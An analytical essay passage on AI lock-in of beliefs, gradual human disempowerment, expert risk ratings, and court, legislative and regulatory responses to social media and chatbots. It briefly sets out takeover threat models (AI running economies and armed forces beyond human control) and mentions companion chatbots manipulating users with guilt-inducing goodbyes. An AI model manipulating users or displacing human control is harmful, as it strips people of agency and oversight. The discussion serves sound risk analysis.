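*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, models roughly the loss of trust in one's own experience. In the model, people estimate something about the world from their own observations and from an AI that has learned from everybody's beliefs. They end up counting the same evidence twice. For example, a woman tells the AI what she thinks, the AI repeats it more confidently because it has also learned from a thousand other users, and she treats this as new evidence.

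Let $N$ people share one AI, let $\lambda_1$ be the weight each person gives to the AI's confidence, and let $\lambda_2$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's. The group can become permanently stuck on a false belief if:

$$N\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 1,000 people, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.003$, the product is 1.5, so each piece of shared evidence becomes one and a half times as strong with each turn of the loop. After ten turns, an observation from the first day has counted about 171 times in total, while one made today has counted once. People keep observing the world, but new observations can no longer change their minds. If the product were 0.5, the early observation would never count more than twice, and the group would eventually get the right answer.

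The model is useful because it shows how a large group can become locked into a false belief even if no individual is very gullible. However, it assumes that people and AI never learn to discount echoes of their own beliefs. In practice, developers can filter AI-generated text out of their training data, and people have experiences that strongly contradict false beliefs. A community locked into the belief that its bridge was safe would revise that belief if the bridge collapsed. Moral and political beliefs rarely get such a clear test, so they are more plausible candidates for lock-in.

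Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played the users, and diversity fell in these simulations too. They then looked for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they typed. The variety of concepts in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new versions of the GPT models, and the drops lasted.

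This is consistent with the hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or tasks, or it may give a narrower range of answers without narrowing anyone's beliefs. The data also don't establish whether the surviving ideas were false. The study shows that a loop of this kind could lock in a mistake, and that conversations with one chatbot became less varied at the expected times. It doesn't show whether any real population has become less able to correct its mistakes.

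### Cultures have changed before

Within a few centuries, most Europeans stopped farming, learning their trade from their parents and organising the year around the church. A medieval villager might have seen this as the loss of everything worth having, but few of his descendants would want to go back. Printing helped standardise languages, but it also multiplied the ideas people could express in them. If people survived such changes and mostly welcomed them, they may do the same with a culture shaped by AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this argument, noting that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies.

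Proponents reply that every earlier culture needed human carriers. A belief that destroyed the community holding it usually disappeared with it, while neighbouring communities survived. This was horrible for the people concerned, but it limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems can keep an idea going without human believers, that limit disappears. And if most of the world consults the same few models, there may be fewer communities with different ideas.

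The second worry is easier to check than the first, and the evidence so far is mixed. An assistant that nudges an Indian essayist towards American habits can also translate a Tamil novel for a reader in Ohio. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America suggests measuring a culture's influence as well as its variety. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more ambitious work and reach larger audiences, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while having little influence over what happens to humanity.

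### Loss of capacities or loss of survival

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued in a 2023 essay for The Conversation that AI is an existential threat only in a philosophical sense. He wrote that people become good at making judgements by making them, that they think critically because they have to, and that algorithms replace chance encounters with planned ones. If software takes over these parts of life, he argued, the species will survive but its way of life will be poorer.

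This view fits the present evidence better than any forecast of catastrophe. The trials of chatbots in schools and workplaces found losses of learning, which is the kind of harm he had in mind, and nothing they found threatens anyone's life. Those who fear worse can reply that people would also need judgement to notice a larger danger and respond to it. That link is reasonable, but it isn't enough to show that poorer judgement would lead to extinction. A society with poor judgement can survive its mistakes, as societies often have, if it still controls its own food, police and power stations.

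*Gradual Disempowerment* connects lasting influence to a threat to humanity through its last premise, that people who can't command resources or influence decisions may eventually be unable to secure food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of control effectively irreversible, though two different situations could make it last. In one, people are content with what AI provides and never try to take back control. This is lock-in, and it would end if enough of them changed their minds. In the other, people want control back but can't get it, because the economy runs without their work and the police are machines that don't refuse orders. Only the second situation is strictly irreversible, and it requires AI that can maintain factories, power grids and armed forces without human help.

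No country is in that position, and Kulveit and colleagues say it is still possible to intervene. To tell whether the process has begun, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. If human labour's share of income fell substantially but governments still treated their citizens as well as before, the first premise would look much weaker.

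### How experts rate the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. This could leave people disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". Only the 127 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated its severity. Each divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

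Loss of agency was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe on average, which were led by dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from loss of agency was between 5% and 10% if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. The estimate was presumably higher if they carry on as before, since the experts expected precautions to reduce the severity of every risk.

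The study's 5% chance of catastrophe within five years is based on a broad definition of catastrophe. The definition included over a million deaths and global authoritarian lock-in, but also financial losses of \$100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. One expert, commenting on unemployment, noted that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of \$100,000 would qualify, even if the future turned out well for nearly everyone. The rating is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, or even of permanent disempowerment.

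The scale also fits this risk badly. Its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not loss of agency, so an expert who expected people to become comfortable, safe and powerless would have had trouble recording that view. Five years is also a short time for a process that is gradual by definition. One participant argued that although the worst outcomes might come later, the best chances to prevent them might all fall within those five years.

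The experts had different dangers in mind, so an average of their answers doesn't measure belief in any one argument. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support.

The panel may also lean towards worry. Its members study AI risks for a living, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The repeated rounds help members correct misunderstandings, but they can't supply evidence that no member has.

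In its headline summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The experts did not make that estimate, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several of them.

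The ratings show that a large group of experts take loss of agency seriously, though they rank other dangers higher. They may also worry about it in ways the scale didn't capture. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

Some individual estimates are far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. His figure doesn't contradict the panel's, because he was estimating a much worse outcome over a much longer period. Neither he nor the panel had a track record of similar predictions by which to judge their estimates.

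## Attempts to reverse the effects: courts, age limits and redesign

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left the company. Facebook's researchers wrote on one slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure was weaker than it sounded, because it covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies and relied on their own judgement of Instagram's part in it. But the documents showed the public that the company had suspected a problem and had mostly kept quiet.

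The last step in the argument is that AI-driven products weaken people's ability to correct those products. The years since Haugen's disclosures are a rough test of this claim.

| Response | Date | Time since the first documents |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram pauses work on a version for children | September 2021 | 2 weeks |
| American states sue Meta | October 2023 | 2 years 1 month |
| Australia's age limit takes effect | December 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
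| The EU issues preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design | February 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
| A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | March 2026 | 4 years 6 months |
| Meta settles with nearly every state | August 2026 | 4 years 11 months |

Haugen did not cause all of this. In 2020, the EU had already proposed the law it is now using against TikTok. Australia's age limit grew out of a plan by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife urged him to act, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. The national parliament passed its version within a year of his announcement, so most of the delay came before any politician with enough power wanted a law.

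### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley, was 20 and said she had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users. The jury awarded her \$3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another \$3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

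The jury could accept that and still find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm, which in California means more than a remote or trivial one. The negligence need not be the only cause, and nine of the twelve jurors have to think it was more likely than not a substantial factor. Meta blamed Kaley's difficult childhood, but the apps could still be a substantial cause even if her childhood was the main one. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that such a childhood gave the companies more reason to protect her.

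A verdict about one person says very little about the average effect on everyone else. To see how far apart the two can be, let $R$ be the risk of depression among people who use an app divided by the risk the same people would have had without it. If the app never prevents depression in anyone, the share of depressed users who would have been well without it is:

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

Suppose 10% of girls would become depressed without the app and 12% do with it. Then $R$ is 1.2, and one in six of the depressed girls would not have become depressed without the app. A jury that had only these figures should reject every individual claim, because each girl would probably have been depressed anyway, even though the app would have made 20,000 girls in every million depressed. An app that is harmless on average could also have badly hurt Kaley.

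Jonathan Haidt cites a threefold difference between heavy and light users. This would put the share at two-thirds if heavy use caused the whole difference, but he and his critics disagree about whether it did. Kaley's jurors had more than averages to go on, because they heard how she used the apps and what else was happening in her life. They still had to guess, as anyone would, what she would have been like without the apps.

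The verdict is better evidence about what the companies did. For example, documents shown at the trial revealed that Meta allowed filters that alter a user's appearance even though employees and 18 experts had warned that the filters could be harmful. A court could get such documents when outside researchers could not.

The appeals may instead depend on Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects companies from liability for what their users post. Because of this law, Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into content. The question is fair because the effect of endless scrolling is hard to separate from the effect of the posts. A higher court could overturn the verdict on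 this ground without deciding whether the apps hurt her.

### Settlements in place of trials

At the start of December 2026, Kaley's case was still the only Los Angeles test case with a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the next one, and the plaintiff then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). Two more teenagers were due to have a joint trial in November. By the time jury selection was under way, Snap was the only remaining defendant, and it settled too, as Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The first school district chosen for trial had already settled with all the companies. The next test trials are due in March 2027.

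Settling makes sense for both sides. Meta's 2025 revenue was \$201 billion, so it takes in the \$6 million awarded to Kaley about every 16 minutes, but 1,500 awards of that size would total \$9 billion. Plaintiffs get their money without waiting for an appeal. However, the public loses executives' testimony and higher-court rulings on the law. Snap's chief executive was expected to testify in the November trial.

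The largest settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland in August, about a week after the trial began. Meta agreed to pay 48 states and several territories up to \$18 billion over ten years, or \$17 billion by California's count. Annual payments would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and its shares rose on the day, according to KSL's *Meta reaches $18 billion settlement with Utah, other states in landmark trial*. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. New Mexico had won its own case, in which the penalties have reached \$942 million.

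The changes to Instagram and Facebook in Meta's settlement with the states matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta will also hide like counts from these users, silence their notifications during school hours and pay for an independent auditor. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

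But teenagers will have to turn on a chronological feed or turn off autoplay themselves, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026). Few probably will, since few used Instagram's optional reminder to take a break. So the deal limits how long teenagers can look at the feed but leaves the feed mostly unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified in Oakland, compared this to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day.

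The deactivation studies found that people tend to replace one app with another, and one clause of the settlement deals with this. Under it, \$5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and Meta's daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to follow. It would like its competitors to have the same restrictions, but it is also right that a limit on one app does little if the others have none.

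None of the default limits apply to adults. They can set some of the new controls for themselves, which they could mostly do before.

### Australia's age limit after a year

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. The law penalises companies that fail to do so, but not children or their parents. The strongest argument for such a law is that teenagers who stay on an app mainly because their friends are there need to leave together, as the study of American students and TikTok suggested.

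So far most of them haven't left. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, but many children had several accounts or made new ones. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. The table combines the study's early results as reported in Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* and *Ten Months Logged Out?*, a review of the ban's first ten months in the church magazine Insights.

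| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | First three months |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Use messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Use social media without their parents knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

(The last row is the share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks.)

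A smaller study of 408 adolescents in the *BMJ* also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still on the restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15% to 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, 9% to 29% had used someone else's, and up to 11% had tried private browsing. However, many children had no need to evade the ban, since about half of those who kept their accounts in eSafety's survey said the platform had never asked their age. This looks more like weak enforcement than proof that an age limit can't work. In September, parliament passed tougher enforcement rules.

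In the *BMJ* study, daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell a little among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. This is slightly encouraging, because use might have risen among the younger groups too without the law, but a study of 408 participants is weak evidence for that.

In *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, Holt (2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots, despite some concern that they would turn to chatbots instead of social media.

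By late 2026 the main published results still covered only the first three months, and we can't tell from them whether the law has improved anyone's wellbeing. Even two years of data may not be enough. Suppose giving up social media improves a child's wellbeing by 0.17 SD, the more optimistic of the pooled estimates from randomised trials. If only 4.4% of children give it up because of the law, the average improvement across all children is 0.0075 SD. By the formula used earlier for advertising trials, detecting that would require about 280,000 children in each of two groups. If eSafety finds no effect on wellbeing, the most likely explanation will be that most children carried on as before, so the finding won't be evidence that social media is harmless.

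The law may do more for children who are now too young to have accounts. Malinauskas said part of the aim was to get in before children were hooked, and a child who was eight in 2025 won't turn 16 until 2033. The law may not last that long in its present form, because the High Court is hearing a claim that it restricts political communication. France's top court has already blocked the country's ban for under-15s.

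Australia has also proposed letting users opt out of algorithmic feeds. Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. An opt-out costs little to provide, and people who like recommendations can keep them. But its effect may be limited, because most participants in the X experiment were using the default algorithmic feed when the experiment began, and people who do switch keep the accounts the algorithm led them to follow.

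### European and Chinese rules

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms in the EU must assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports that the European Commission thinks TikTok has neglected both duties. The Commission's task is easier than Kaley's because it only has to show that TikTok failed to look properly for a foreseeable risk or to do enough about it, not that TikTok made a particular person ill.

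In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes". According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

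The November findings concern the proxy objective itself. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch. It suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want. The feed would then no longer show someone more videos about self-harm because they couldn't look away from earlier ones. No American settlement has required such a change.

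These conclusions are provisional, and TikTok can reply before the Commission decides. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about \$11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the \$186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024. Almost three years later, only the part about advertising transparency had ended, with binding commitments from TikTok, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for clear, binding design rules for all platforms instead of small fixes. General rules would at least spare the Commission from making the same case against each company.

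China has moved faster on chatbots. Its rules on human-like AI services, which cover companions that imitate a person's character, took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the government published a draft. The draft told companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and to remind users to take a break after two continuous hours. It also barred them from designing services to replace users' social lives and from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave. That last rule is aimed at behaviour much like the guilt-inducing goodbyes that Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found in companion apps.

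However, a company has to monitor its users' emotions to detect dependence. The draft also banned content that endangers national security, a term Chinese authorities interpret very broadly. A government can use the same rules to protect lonely users from manipulative chatbots and to find out what those users have told them.

### Feeds that rank by what people say they value

Researchers have already built feeds of the kind the Commission seems to want. In 2025 Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people on X set how much they wanted to see of values such as caring, tradition and power, and used a language model to rate how strongly each post expressed them. For example, a user might give caring a weight of 2 and power a weight of −1. A post about a food bank rated 0.8 for caring and 0.1 for power would score 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. A boast about a new car rated 0.1 for caring and 0.9 for power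 would score −0.7 and appear far lower in the feed.

Participants created feeds that reflected their values and differed a good deal from the ones X gave them. The experiments did not test whether people would still want such a feed after six months, and someone who asks for more posts about science and charity may later miss the gossip.

Another weakness of ranking posts by stated preferences is that it could make a feed more of an echo chamber. When Smitha Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other party, but users also tended to ask for posts from their own side. The experiments on Facebook suggest that echo chambers may not matter much for polarisation, though they tested only a reduction in like-minded posts.

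*Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by an expert group, published through the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, recommends that platforms disclose what their algorithms optimise for. It also recommends that they offer at least one feed designed for users' long-term benefit and make it the default for minors. Its most valuable proposal is that platforms keep randomly chosen users on a different design for a year or more and publish the results, because this would produce evidence on whether effects last, which nearly every experiment on feeds lacks.

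Platforms have usually been more willing to add a setting than to change a default. Instagram tested hiding like counts in 2019, gave users the option in 2021, and is now due to hide them for all American teenagers covered by the settlement. In December 2025 it began letting users see and edit the topics its software predicts they like. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets people choose from thousands of feeds that other users have built.

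Companies also drop changes when their priorities shift. Facebook's emergency measures against untrustworthy news in 2020 were temporary. Meta began showing less political content in 2021 and reversed the policy in January 2025. Lost engagement doesn't fully explain companies' reluctance to make lasting changes, as the feeds tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms. But a company has little reason to accept even a small loss if its competitors don't.

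### Whether correction can keep up with AI

Juries, parliaments and regulators have all acted against some of the world's richest companies, in several cases with the support of large majorities of voters. This is strong evidence that feeds have not destroyed people's ability to object to them. Australian parents, for example, plainly still want to correct the effects of feeds, whereas in the extreme version of the fifth link people would no longer want to correct anything.

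The correction came late. Instagram was nearly 16 years old when Meta settled with the states, and Kaley had been using it for about 11 years before her verdict. Neither the settlement nor the verdict helped people who were teenagers in 2012. If some effects of childhood use do last, protecting the next generation won't undo them. The legal changes also mostly cover children, and the adults whose politics and habits worried many of the researchers still have the same feeds.

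The first laws on chatbots have come sooner. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's launch. Among other things, it requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Lawmakers, parents and journalists had presumably learned from social media.

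But the products also change faster. The states' case against Meta took 34 months from filing to settlement, while OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 21 months. A lawsuit of that length about one model could end long after the company had replaced it. General duties remain applicable for longer than rules about particular features. A ban on obstructing people who want to leave still applies to next year's chatbot, whereas a ban on infinite scroll doesn't affect products without that feature.

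The effects of social media may also prove easier to reverse than those of AI. The jurors in Los Angeles could understand the evidence against Instagram without Instagram's help. In a few years, a regulator investigating an AI company may have to read millions of internal documents, and will probably ask an AI system to summarise them. If only a few companies make systems good enough for the job, the regulator may be relying on one made by the company under investigation, or by a competitor with the same interests.
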